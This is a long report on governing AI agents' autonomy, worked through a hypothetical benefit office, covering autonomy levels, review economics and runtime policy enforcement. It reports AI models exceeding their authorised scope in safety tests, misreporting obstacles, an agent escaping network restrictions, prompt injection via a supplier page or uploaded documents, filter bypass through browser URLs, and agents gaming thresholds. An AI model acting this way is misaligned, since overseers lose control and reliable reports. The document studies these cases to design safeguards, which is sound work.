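In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the reliance on judgment by giving each task a continuous autonomy score, based on delegation, consultation and collaboration between the user and the agent. They tested it in a simulation of the beer distribution game, where companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. The score was only weakly connected with costs, and more autonomy helped companies near the start of the chain but harmed those nearer the customer.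 Even with a precise measure of autonomy, an organisation would therefore still have to decide how much to permit. Someone also has to choose what goes into the formula, so the score doesn't remove judgment entirely.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates for AI agents. This body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at a particular level and no higher. The certifying body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Minor updates could go through a faster renewal.

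Such certificates are still a proposal. If they existed, they could save the benefit office some testing, but the office would still have to check that its payment software matched the environment on the certificate and decide how much of the certified autonomy to allow.

### From capability to permission at ExxonMobil

ExxonMobil had been reviewing AI projects for two years, with risk questionnaires and trained advisers, but it had no clear definitions for agents. Zheng and colleagues added five capability levels, C1 to C5, and five "Allowed Autonomy Levels", A1 to A5. An agent's autonomy level can't have a higher number than its capability level.

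| | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the company lets it do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Carry out one limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people carry everything out |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | Carry out several steps under supervision |
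| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving individual steps |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Make and carry out decisions under a policy that people set beforehand |

Reviewers follow a flowchart. They first rate the capability of the whole system, and the permitted level can't exceed that rating. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the system's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider lower levels, down to A1. If the risk is too high even at A1, developers have to redesign the application before the company uses it.

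Reviewers who start at a ceiling and work down will end up with the most autonomy whose risk they can accept, even if nobody needs that much. If the benefit office started at full human control and asked what each further step would gain, it might often stop at a lower level of autonomy.

The data-repair agent has capability C4, so reviewers could have considered A4, but they chose A3. In the agent's favour, people can check its output against the true state of the data, each specialist reasons for only three or four steps at a time, and its repairs are reversible. But an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data, waste a lot of computing power, or reduce data quality without anyone noticing. Zheng and colleagues think A2, where the agent would only recommend repairs, would also have been workable. The company can move between A2 and A3 without rating the agent's capability again.

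These reasons partly conflict, because people can reverse a bad repair only if they notice it, and one of the stated risks is an unnoticed loss of quality. A3 is also a very broad permission. An action at this level must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some other way of limiting the damage. This could describe approval, a veto, or an agent that acts freely while people correct it afterwards, so an auditor who reads "A3" in a file still has to ask what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

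The other system, which advises oil-field engineers, has capability C3 and permission A2. Unlike the data agent's repairs, its conclusions can't be checked against independent facts, and many of the resulting actions are irreversible. Based on this comparison, any office could usefully ask whether someone can verify a system's output and whether someone can undo the resulting action.

The two deployments show that a company can rate an agent highly, give it less permission than its capability would allow, and write down why. They don't establish Zheng and colleagues' claim that the framework is effective in managing risk, because the paper reports no error rates or numbers of bad repairs and doesn't compare these agents with similar ones that went through a different review. It is also unknown whether two review teams would choose the same level, and how carefully supervisors check the repairs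 they approve. Both systems ended up exactly one level below their ceilings, so neither case shows what evidence would persuade reviewers to allow the maximum.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

"Is the risk acceptable?" is a large question for one box in a flowchart. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from a research centre at MIT's business school, considers ambiguity as well as risk. Ambiguity is how clearly the data determine the answer. Risk is how serious a wrong decision would be, and how hard to reverse. Together they give four types of decision:

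| | Low risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: automate, with a person watching for patterns | Consequential: automate within set limits, with people monitoring and handling exceptions |
| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: people and AI work out the problem together, and people monitor the results | Strategic: people lead, and AI analyses and suggests |

The matrix draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Its main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. Choosing which customers to include in a marketing campaign counts as routine there, although marketers review the agent's selections before launch. Upgrading a customer's phone plan counts as consequential. The company lets agents act for customers within limits, one of which is that they must never get a price wrong. Managing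 power use across the network counts as strategic because it involves trade-offs between reliability, cost and customers' experience, so an agent recommends and people decide.

The matrix is quick to use, and it separates two situations that a single risk score would merge. But it would misclassify some of the benefit office's refusals. If a claimant plainly lives outside the area, the answer is unambiguous and the stakes are high, so the refusal would count as consequential and the system could send it within set limits. MIT CISR defines high risk by financial, operational or reputational impact, which suits a company assessing its own losses. A customer with the wrong phone plan can usually switch back, but a household without rent money may have no time to appeal.

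Decisions can also move between the four types. One NZ's marketers began by using agents to draft campaign ideas, which people could revise before they had any effect. They are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which MIT CISR regards as a shift from low risk to high. The interviews are good evidence of how executives explain such choices, but they don't show whether the matrix reduces mistakes.

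### When a review is worth its cost

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the choice as a balance between the harm from unreviewed mistakes and the cost of reviewing. Let *a* be the share of actions the system takes without review, *c* the cost of one review and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The average cost per action is then:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of reviews and the second is the harm from everything else. The factor β represents how far mistakes spread. In the book's example, an AI purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page that contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

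If mistakes don't spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is to review every action if *h* is greater than *c* and none if it is smaller. If mistakes spread and *h* is smaller than *c*, the cheapest share of unreviewed actions is (*c* − *h*) ÷ 2β*h*, capped at 100%. For example, with β at 1.5 and expected harm at 30% of the cost of a review, the system should act without review in 78% of cases. If expected harm rises to 80% of the cost, this falls to 8%. These numbers only illustrate the shape of the relationship. According to the book, nobody has estimated the quantities for a real system.

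The equation also assumes that a reviewer catches every mistake. The benefit office can correct this by adding a catch rate, which it could estimate by planting known errors among real cases. Leaving aside the spread of mistakes, a review is then worth the error rate times the harm per error times the catch rate. Suppose a review costs 6 euros, which buys 12 minutes of an officer's time at 30 euros an hour, and officers catch 60% of errors. With invented figures for the three tasks:

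| Task | Error rate | Harm per error | Expected harm per case | Value of a review | Worth 6 euros? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document requests | 5% | €10 | €0.50 | €0.30 | No |
| Grants | 2% | €400 | €8.00 | €4.80 | No |
| Refusals | 3% | €5,000 | €150.00 | €90.00 | Yes |

Whether reviewing grants is worthwhile depends on how many errors officers catch. An unreviewed grant carries 8 euros of expected harm and a review costs 6 euros, so officers must catch more than 75% of errors (6 divided by 8) for the review to prevent more harm than it costs. An officer who catches 60% prevents only 4.80 euros of expected harm per grant. At that rate, the office would spend 36,000 euros a month reviewing all 6,000 grants to prevent 28,800 euros of harm.

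This result is fragile. Reviews would break even if the harm per error were 500 euros instead of 400, or if the error rate were 2.5%, which a test on 500 old grants can't rule out. The result for refusals is much more secure, because a review is worthwhile unless the harm per error is below about 333 euros. Even a careful half-hour review at 15 euros would easily be worth it.

The office also doesn't have to treat all grants alike. Suppose 1,200 of them have conflicting records and an error rate of 6%, while the other 4,800 have an error rate of 1%. The average is still 2%, so an office that classified all grants as a single task would miss the difference. But a review is worth 14.40 euros if the records conflict and 2.40 euros if they agree, so the office should require approval only for grants with conflicting records.

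For the rest, the office can't use the arithmetic to choose between a veto and full autonomy unless it also estimates how often an officer with a veto would stop a mistake. The office can learn its error rates only by checking, so it may make sense to review every grant for the first few months, even at a loss, and use what officers find to decide whether to change the level.

Calculating each task separately also overlooks that the same officers must do all the reviews. Spending half an hour on each refusal already takes up all of the ten officers' 1,500 hours a month. Twelve-minute reviews of all 6,000 grants would take 1,200 of those hours and leave six minutes per refusal. If officers then caught 50% of wrong refusals instead of 60%, the extra harm would be 45,000 euros a month, more than the grant reviews prevent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore includes available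 review capacity as a limit, and it sets a different degree of autonomy for each class of action.

### Harms that should not be priced or averaged

Some people may object to valuing a wrong refusal at 5,000 euros because they think some harms shouldn't have a price. The figure is an average that covers both families who get their money a week late and families who lose their homes. Whoever chooses the figure also decides whose losses count. If the office counted only its own cost of dealing with a wrong refusal, say 150 euros, a review would be worth 2.70 euros, which is less than it costs.

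One answer is that every staffing decision puts an implicit price on mistakes anyway, and people can at least dispute a price that is written down. This seems right for harms the office can compensate, such as a late payment. It is less convincing if a claimant has a right to a human decision, because that right gives little protection if it disappears when reviews become expensive. In the book's model, if the law requires a person to decide, the unreviewed share has to be zero, whatever reviews cost. The benefit office's hard limit on refusals should work the same way. It would still apply if a review cost 100 euros, although by the arithmetic above the review would then be a waste of money.

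Calculations of this kind also let a low score on one risk offset a high score on another. A 2% chance of losing 400 euros and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 8 million euros both have an expected cost of 8 euros, but the office could recover from only the first loss. Averaging has the same effect. Suppose the office scores changing a claimant's bank account from 1 to 5 on four risks. It gives 1 for how often the system gets this wrong, how many claims it affects and how hard mistakes are to detect, but 5 for how hard they are to undo. The average is 2, a low score, even though money sent to the wrong account may be lost permanently.

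It is safer to let each serious risk set its own ceiling and permit no more than the lowest ceiling allows. ExxonMobil's framework already treats capability this way, since an agent can't exceed the limit for its capability even on a task with very little risk. But nearly every task looks bad on some measure, so an office with a dozen ceilings would probably require approval for everything, and its officers would be back to six minutes per refusal. The benefit office could start with ceilings for the two concerns behind its existing hard limits, legal requirements and irreparable harm, and use the arithmetic for grants and document requests.

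## Making a running system keep to its level

Suppose the benefit office has reviewed every grant for a few months and now lets the system pay the simplest ones on its own. The new rule reads: "The system may pay grants of up to 1,000 euros by itself, to a total of 50,000 euros a day. An officer approves all others." Officers would probably find this clear, but a programmer building it into the payment software would soon have questions.

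### What the rule leaves open

The programmer would need to know which actions count as paying a grant. The system may also be able to correct an old grant, add three months of back payments or change the date a household's payments start. All of these send money out, but the rule is clear only about new grants.

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, explains why such gaps are common. Developers determine what a system can do by connecting it to tools, and other people, often in a different team, write the rules about what it should do. In his example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its emails for sensitive data. The agent can still leak the data by putting it in the address of a web page it opens, because the filter doesn't cover the browser. McCann also describes the opposite mismatch, where rules cover things the system can't do. These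 rules prevent nothing and can make an organisation feel safer than it is.

The rule also depends on facts that aren't in the payment request. The request contains the amount but not the day's total, so another program has to keep count. If only grants with matching records qualify as "simplest", a program also has to compare the records. It shouldn't rely on the AI system's account of them, because a system that misreads a payslip may also report that it matches the claim.

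The office also has to decide what happens when no officer is available. The money could wait, or the request could go to a colleague after two hours. If the money went out after two hours without a reply, the office would have a veto instead of approval. Waiting is safer for the office, but the delay hurts a family that needs the money for rent, so passing the request to a colleague seems best.

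The system could split a 1,400-euro grant into two payments of 700 euros, each below the limit. Many agents also pass parts of their work to helper agents, and the rule doesn't specify whether a helper can pay grants too. If five helpers each had their own daily total, they could together pay out 250,000 euros a day without any of them breaking the rule.

### From a proposed action to a log entry

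Engineers usually separate the program that evaluates an action from the one that can stop it. An Internet protocol from 2000 called these the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, applies the same division to AI agents. In the benefit office, a payment would go through four stages:

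1. The AI system proposes an action in a structured request, such as "pay 700 euros to the account on file for claim 4417".
2. A policy component compares the request with the office's rules, using facts from the office's own records.
3. The enforcement point, which here is the payment program, pays the money, holds the request for an officer or rejects it.
4. A log records the request, the rule that applied and the result.

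If an officer approves a held request, the policy component should evaluate the request again before payment, because the claimant may have withdrawn the claim in the meantime. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) report in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that American and allied cybersecurity agencies recommend evaluating the rules at every action instead of once when the agent starts.

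All of this works only if the AI system has no other way to pay. As Zagarella notes, a check that an agent can bypass provides no assurance, however finely it grades the risk. The payment program should therefore hold the only password to the office's bank account. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, distinguish enforced compliance, where no action can happen without passing the check, from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the check itself and could skip it. Their own example is the policy engine of Kyvvu, a company where two of them work. The agent calls the engine before each step, but they don't make clear whether it could skip the call, so it's uncertain which kind of compliance this is.

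Some organisations can't put an enforcement point in front of the agent, because the agent runs on a supplier's computers and the supplier provides only logs. Kaptein and colleagues accept checking those logs afterwards as a fallback, but this can only detect violations, not prevent them.

The office also has to decide what happens when the policy component fails. Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking all actions the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. AgenticRei, a prototype built by Joshi and colleagues, likewise denies an action after any internal error, timeout or missing rule. The benefit office handles about 40 grants per working hour, so a two-hour failure would delay grants to about 80 households. The delay matters, but the office can catch up in the afternoon, whereas it may never recover the money from 80 wrong payments.

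The payment program's scheme is graduated because it has a middle option, holding a request. Zagarella describes a range in which an agent acts autonomously, drafts an action for a person to confirm, or waits for a person's authorisation. A system with only two outcomes still fits the draft as a special case. Kaptein and colleagues call their middle option "steer", which can mean asking for approval, alerting someone, or sending the agent a hint about how to comply.

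An approval also has to belong to one action. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' sample rules, a high-risk agent can act outside the organisation if a human approval appears anywhere earlier in its work on the task. If the rule is taken literally, an officer who approved one email would also have approved the next twenty. The benefit office should store each approval with the claim number, the amount and the account. The payment program can then reject a payment that differs in any of these, and use each approval only once.

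The log needs to record more than "approved, 14:05". In Zagarella's draft, the log includes the assessed risk, the level of assurance that the risk required, whether the action met that level, and whether the check came before the action. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) separates evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets someone judge whether the process was good enough. Its example is a payment that gets a fraud score of 0.72, passes because the threshold for review is 0.75, and turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator would need to know the score, the threshold, the model version and why someone chose that threshold. A log this detailed contains a lot of personal data, so the office also has to limit who can read it.

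### Why an instruction in a prompt isn't enough

It would be easier to put the rule in the prompt, the text the AI model receives with its task. Kaptein and colleagues consider this useful but don't count it as enforcement, because an instruction makes violations less likely but doesn't block those the model still attempts. Suppose the system would break the rule in 2% of 6,000 monthly grants without an instruction and in 0.1% with one. Violations would fall from 120 a month to six, but those six payments would still be made. The rate could also rise suddenly, because a claimant can upload a document with hidden instructions to the model.

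Training a model to stay within its authority has the same limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra continued after the institute had told it that anything not listed was out of scope, and it sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope before taking it.

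The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, the two results show that a perfect score on one test of staying in scope doesn't guarantee that a model will stay in scope on other tasks.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It also didn't always accurately report what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Part of the difficulty seems to be that the persistence an agent needs to finish a hard task can also take it past a limit. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task,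 and that OpenAI finds it hard to balance this against staying in scope.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An organisation that uses such a model should therefore take its log from the enforcement point, not from the agent's own account.

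Enforcement outside the model can also have gaps. On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not end until about two and a half hours later. The agent used a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The benefit office could face a similar delay if its monitoring only emails a manager, because the system can go on paying until somebody reads the message.

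### A policy as a function

Kaptein and colleagues write each rule, or policy, as a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s∗, Σ) → [0, 1]

The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate policy *j*. The function has four inputs:

| Input | Meaning | In the benefit office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The agent's identity and what the organisation has registered about it, such as its owner, purpose and tools | The grant system, owned by the head of benefits |
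| Pᵢ | The path so far, meaning every step the agent has taken on this task, with its inputs and outputs | Opened claim 4417, read two payslips, calculated the grant |
| s∗ | The action the agent proposes to take next | Pay 700 euros |
| Σ | Facts shared across all agents and tasks | The system has paid 49,600 euros alone today |

The function must give the same result every time it gets the same inputs. The agent may behave differently each time it does a task, but an auditor must be able to repeat the evaluation and get the result recorded in the log.

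Ordinary access control is a simple case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It can allow the grant system to use the payment program or forbid it to send email. It usually can't take account of what the agent did earlier, which some rules depend on. For example, the benefit system may need to read a claimant's medical file to assess a disability supplement, and to write to her landlord to confirm the rent. Each step is acceptable on its own, but if the system writes to the landlord after reading the file, the letter could reveal her illness. To hold that letter for an officer, the policy component needs a record that the system has opened the file.

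Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a few running values for each task, such as the most sensitive data the agent has opened, whether a person has approved anything and how many steps the agent has taken. A policy check can then use these values instead of rereading the agent's whole path at every step. Most of their sample policies give a score of only 0 or 1. One exception covers sending data outside the organisation, and its score rises with the sensitivity of what the agent has opened. If the most sensitive data it has opened is rated 3 out of 5, any outside message scores 0.6.

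The policy engine then combines the scores into the probability that the action violates at least one policy:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

The engine allows, steers or blocks the action depending on how high *v* is. Blocking every action would prevent violations but also stop all work, so Kaptein and colleagues aim to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping expected violations within a set limit.

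With this formula, ten policies that each give a score of 0.1 produce a *v* of 0.65, so the engine might block an action that no single policy would have stopped, a problem Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge. The multiplication also treats violations as independent, although two policies about outside email will often flag the same message. In Kyvvu's product, the scores currently indicate how serious a concern is rather than how probable a violation is, because nobody has enough labelled records to check how often a score of 0.7 turns out to be a violation.

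A single combined number also doesn't show what kind of rule the action would break. A grant that needs an officer's approval and a forbidden change of bank account would both score 1, but the payment program should hold the grant and reject the change. The benefit office would do better to attach an outcome to each rule and apply the strictest outcome that any rule requires, which doesn't involve probabilities.

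### Sixty-two grants and one more

The office's payment rules, in a form that software can apply, might be:

- Reject any request that changes the account a claimant is paid into.
- Hold any grant above 1,000 euros.
- Hold any grant that would bring the amount the system has paid alone today above 50,000 euros.
- Pay everything else.

By early afternoon the system has paid 62 grants worth 49,600 euros. The next requests go like this:

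| Request | Total before | Outcome | Total afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant of €700 | €49,600 | Held, because the total would be €50,300 | €49,600 |
| Grant of €300 | €49,600 | Paid | €49,900 |
| Grant of €1,200 | €49,900 | Held, because it is above €1,000 | €49,900 |
| Grant of €80 to a new account | €49,900 | Rejected | €49,900 |

The 700-euro grant is well under the limit for a single grant, and the system could have paid it at nine in the morning. A payment program that checked each request separately would still pay it now. The policy component needs the day's total as well as the request. In Kaptein and colleagues' terms, that total belongs in Σ, because the path P covers one task and each claim is a separate task.

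When an officer approves the 700 euros, the payment doesn't count towards the total, because the limit applies only to what the system pays without approval. The household owed 300 euros gets its money before the household owed 700, even though its request came later. The office could avoid paying out of order by holding every grant after the first one that would take the total over the limit, but then 400 euros of the day's allowance would go unused and officers would have more grants to approve.

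The trace also assumes that requests arrive one at a time. If two 300-euro grants arrive together, two copies of the payment program can each read a total of 49,600, calculate 49,900 and pay. The real total is then 50,200. To prevent this, the program must check the total and add the new amount in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's shared records update with a delay and may miss violations when many agents work at once.

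If a daily limit resets at midnight, the system could pay 50,000 euros just before and another 50,000 just after. Applying the limit to the last 24 hours instead of the calendar day prevents this. The office also needs to total the payments for each claim to stop the system from splitting a 1,400-euro grant in two.

The safest rule is probably that a helper agent never has more authority than the agent that called it, and that everything it spends counts towards the same total. Kaptein and colleagues list what else a helper should pass back as an unsolved problem, though they want at least the sensitivity of the data it opened to carry over. Otherwise, a helper could read the medical file and return a summary, and the main agent could write to the landlord as if nobody had opened the file.

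Helpers also make logs harder to use. Solozobov compared four kinds of decision system on whether they could supply six types of evidence about a decision. Systems with fixed rules could fully supply five of the six, while systems of AI agents could fully supply none, because the decision, the records and the responsibility are spread across several agents. This is one researcher's analysis, not a test of real systems. In the benefit office, a shared case number on every request would at least let an investigator link the records.

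The daily total limits the damage from an error that repeats. If an employer changes the layout of its payslips and the system misreads every one of them, the office can lose at most 50,000 euros a day in payments that no officer approved. But the limit may be too low for normal work. If the 300 grants on an ordinary day average 800 euros, they total 240,000 euros, and about four fifths of them would wait for an officer. At 12 minutes each, that adds nearly 48 hours of work a day for ten officers who already spend all their time on refusals. They might start approving grants without reading them.

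The office could have found this out beforehand. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy for a while in a mode where it only records what it would have done. A week of such records would show how many grants the limit would hold. The office could then raise the limit, hire officers or restrict the system to a smaller group of claims.

### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

Some rules concern what has to happen after an action. When the system pays a grant, for example, the claimant should get a letter that explains the calculation. Joshi and colleagues argue that most policy software handles this badly because it can only permit or deny. AgenticRei uses a policy language called Rei, which has four kinds of rule:

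| Kind of rule | Joshi and colleagues' payments example | A version for the benefit office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | The agent may make a high-value payment if a treasury officer has approved it | The system may pay a grant of up to €1,000 |
| Prohibition | The agent may not make high-value payments by itself | The system may not change a bank account |
| Duty | After a payment above the reporting threshold, the agent must file a report within 15 days | After a payment, the claimant must get an explanation within two days |
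| Waiver | No report is necessary if the other party is legally exempt | No letter is necessary if the claimant reads her notices online |

AgenticRei represents each proposed action as three facts: who would perform it, what it is and what it affects. It then looks for matching rules and denies the action if none permits it.

Rules can also contradict each other. The prohibition forbids a payment that the treasury officer's approval permits, so the policy contains a further rule that gives the permission priority. An auditor can see this ranking, which is an improvement on software where the result depends on the order in which the rules were listed. Ranking also creates a risk for hard limits, so the benefit office has to make sure that nobody can add a permission that outranks the ban on changing bank accounts.

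Rules can apply to whole categories. A ban on reading protected health information covers treatment plans and genetic test results if someone has classified them as health information. When the office starts collecting a new kind of medical form, it only has to classify the form correctly for every existing rule about health data to apply.

Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions. AgenticRei registers each duty with a deadline and alerts someone if the deadline passes, but it relies on the agent to carry out the duty. It adds the duty to the text returned with the action's result, so the duty is again an instruction to a model. The benefit office can avoid this problem for explanation letters by having the payment program send them.

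Joshi and colleagues somewhat overstate how much of this is impossible with existing software. They call duties "structurally inexpressible" in ordinary policy engines but also describe a workaround, in which the policy author writes a separate rule to check whether the follow-up happened and links the two by hand. AgenticRei itself evaluates each action against a stable set of rules and doesn't keep a history of the agent's session, so a separate counter would have to supply the office's daily total with every request. It is still a prototype and only simulates the check that an approval came from the treasury officer.

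The strongest reason to write limits this way may be that it makes drift easier to detect. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that relaxed an agent's confirmation requirements bit by bit. If the 1,000-euro limit is part of the policy, each entry in AgenticRei's log records which version of the policy was in force, so an auditor can find the first payment made under a higher limit.

### What the tests have measured

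Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In preliminary measurements on one computer, AgenticRei evaluated each action in under 10 milliseconds. At that rate, checking the benefit office's 300 daily grants would take less than three seconds.

There is much less evidence on whether enforcement prevents harm. The most relevant test comes from *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, in which Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) designed a governance layer for AI agents that control robots. The layer checks each action before it starts, monitors it as the robot carries it out, and can interrupt it, undo it or hand control to a person. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the researchers compared the layer with five other arrangements, including one that filters actions against a written constitution.

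The governance layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, with a margin of 2.7 points. When conditions changed partway through a task, robots with the layer continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% for robots without it. The layer detected 61.3% of violations that arose during an action, while the other arrangements detected none. After a failure, it recovered 90.7% of the time without breaking a policy.

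These numbers support having some enforcement over having none, but they are weaker evidence that an elaborate scheme is better than a simple one. The simpler filters did as well as the full layer at stopping forbidden actions before they started. The full layer's advantage came during the action, where the filters scored zero because they only check beforehand. An unsafe continuation rate of 22.2% is also high for a robot near people. Qin and colleagues tested their own design, and only in simulation, so an independent team with real robots might get different results.

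A benefit payment is instantaneous, so the office would gain little from monitoring it in progress. The office's results would depend mostly on the check before each payment, where the simple and elaborate methods performed equally well.

No published test appears to compare graduated enforcement with a plain allow-or-deny rule for the same agent and tasks. The main results from *Harnessing Embodied Agents* don't settle the question, because they don't separate the effect of asking a person from the effects of monitoring and recovery. The benefit office could run a small comparison on 1,000 old claims with known errors. It would process them once with no enforcement, once with a payment program that can only pay or reject, and once with a program that can also hold. It should count wrong payments, delayed correct payments and hours of officers' work. Leaving out the hours would favour the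 graduated version, which prevents some mistakes only by giving people more work.

A second paper by Qin, Luan and colleagues, *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), proposes measuring how well people can govern robots, in addition to whether the robots finish their tasks. Its measures include how often a system uses a capability without permission, how quickly a person can take over, and how complete the log is. The office could adapt these measures before it turns on the new rule. A tester would try to reuse an approval to pay a grant, send two requests at once near the daily limit, call the payment program from a helper agent, and turn off the policy component to see whether the payments stop.

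### Harm that the checks miss

A payment can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. If the system misreads a payslip and calculates a grant of 640 euros instead of 412, the payment program still pays, because the amount is below 1,000 euros, the claim is valid and the account is unchanged. Similarly, a letter can go to the right person at the right time but contain a false explanation.

Software that examines content can catch some of this, such as a stranger's identity number in a letter. But McCann argues that no filter can catch every harmful text without also stopping harmless ones, because nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough for ordinary language. For grants, it is better to turn the question of content into one that a program can check. If the employer reports wages directly to the tax authority, an ordinary calculator can work out the grant from those figures, and the payment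 program can hold any claim where the two amounts differ. Explanation letters don't have a single correct version, so officers would have to read a sample.

Another common objection is that harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. Rules that take account of the path address this directly, but only for combinations that someone has thought of. The office can write a rule about medical files and landlords because the danger is easy to imagine. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan around the rules. They consider this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile, because an agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could learn to stay just under each threshold. They suggest that the policy component might simulate the agent's next few steps before allowing one, but they don't know whether this can be made reliable. The AI Security Institute's finding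 that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised a limit and went past it anyway makes their assumption look weaker than it did when they published in March.

Requiring a person's approval at the end doesn't fully solve the problem either. An officer who doesn't know about the medical file may see nothing wrong with the letter to the landlord, so the payment or mail program should show her which earlier step caused the hold.

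Agents that write their own programs are a further difficulty. If the system writes a script and runs it, the policy component may register one action, "run script", even if the script sends 40 emails. Inspecting the script beforehand doesn't fully solve this. McCann bases this point on Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953, which implies that no method can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour will comply with a given rule. Inspection can still find problems in many scripts.

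McCann proposes instead to let programs perform any calculation but give them no direct means of acting. To send an email, a script has to submit a request, which a separate program checks in the same way as any other. The office then doesn't have to predict what the script will do, because each of the 40 emails reaches the mail program separately. This requires a closed environment in which the script can't open its own network connection, and the incident at OpenAI in September shows how a small gap can defeat such an environment. McCann, whose company Mashin works on this kind of software, reports computer-checked proofs that such a design can cover every action.

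The proofs are about whether the software applies the rules, and McCann is clear that they don't show whether the rules are any good. If the benefit office's policy counts a one-off bonus as monthly income, a system that enforces the policy perfectly will underpay every household that got one.

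## Raising and lowering the level on evidence

The benefit office set its first levels with little experience of the system at work. After a few months of experience, some of those levels will look too strict or too generous. To change them, the office needs evidence of how the system performs, someone who can authorise a higher level for a task (promotion), a trigger that lowers the level when results get worse (demotion), and a rule for regaining a lost level. Managers tend to plan for promotion because it saves work, but a scheme that never demotes a task can only move it towards full autonomy.

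### Assistants that decided when to ask

Researchers were studying software that changes its own level of autonomy, which they called adjustable autonomy, long before today's AI agents. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each assistant, called Friday, acted for one person, rescheduling meetings, ordering lunch and volunteering its user to give presentations. The hard part was deciding when to ask the user instead of acting.

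The first version learned from users' past answers both what to do and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues sat in a meeting room with no news of the missing person. The researchers then made Friday act alone if its user didn't answer within five minutes. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Tambe's assistant wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

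The time limit failed because a user's silence didn't make the assistant any better at the decision. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with planned sequences of steps. Friday could ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again and only then decide. To compare sequences, it valued a decision made at time *t* roughly like this:

value(*t*) = expected quality of the decision − cost of waiting until *t* − cost of any postponement

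The new version weighted each value by the chance that the person would answer at that moment, and chose the sequence with the highest total. It made many thousands of these choices, which the researchers considered consistently sensible. Some users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions.

Friday determined who decided each case by its own calculation. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) describes a system that learns from people's feedback which level of autonomy it can handle, and proves that it reaches the right level under standard assumptions. The benefit office couldn't let such a system choose its own level, however good its calculations, because a person has to be accountable for the permission.

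### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, combine learning from feedback with a person's authorisation. Their framework gives each of a system's skills its own state:

| State | What the system may do | What the person does | Closest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-L0, observe only | Study how people work, with no output | Guides what it infers | Full human control |
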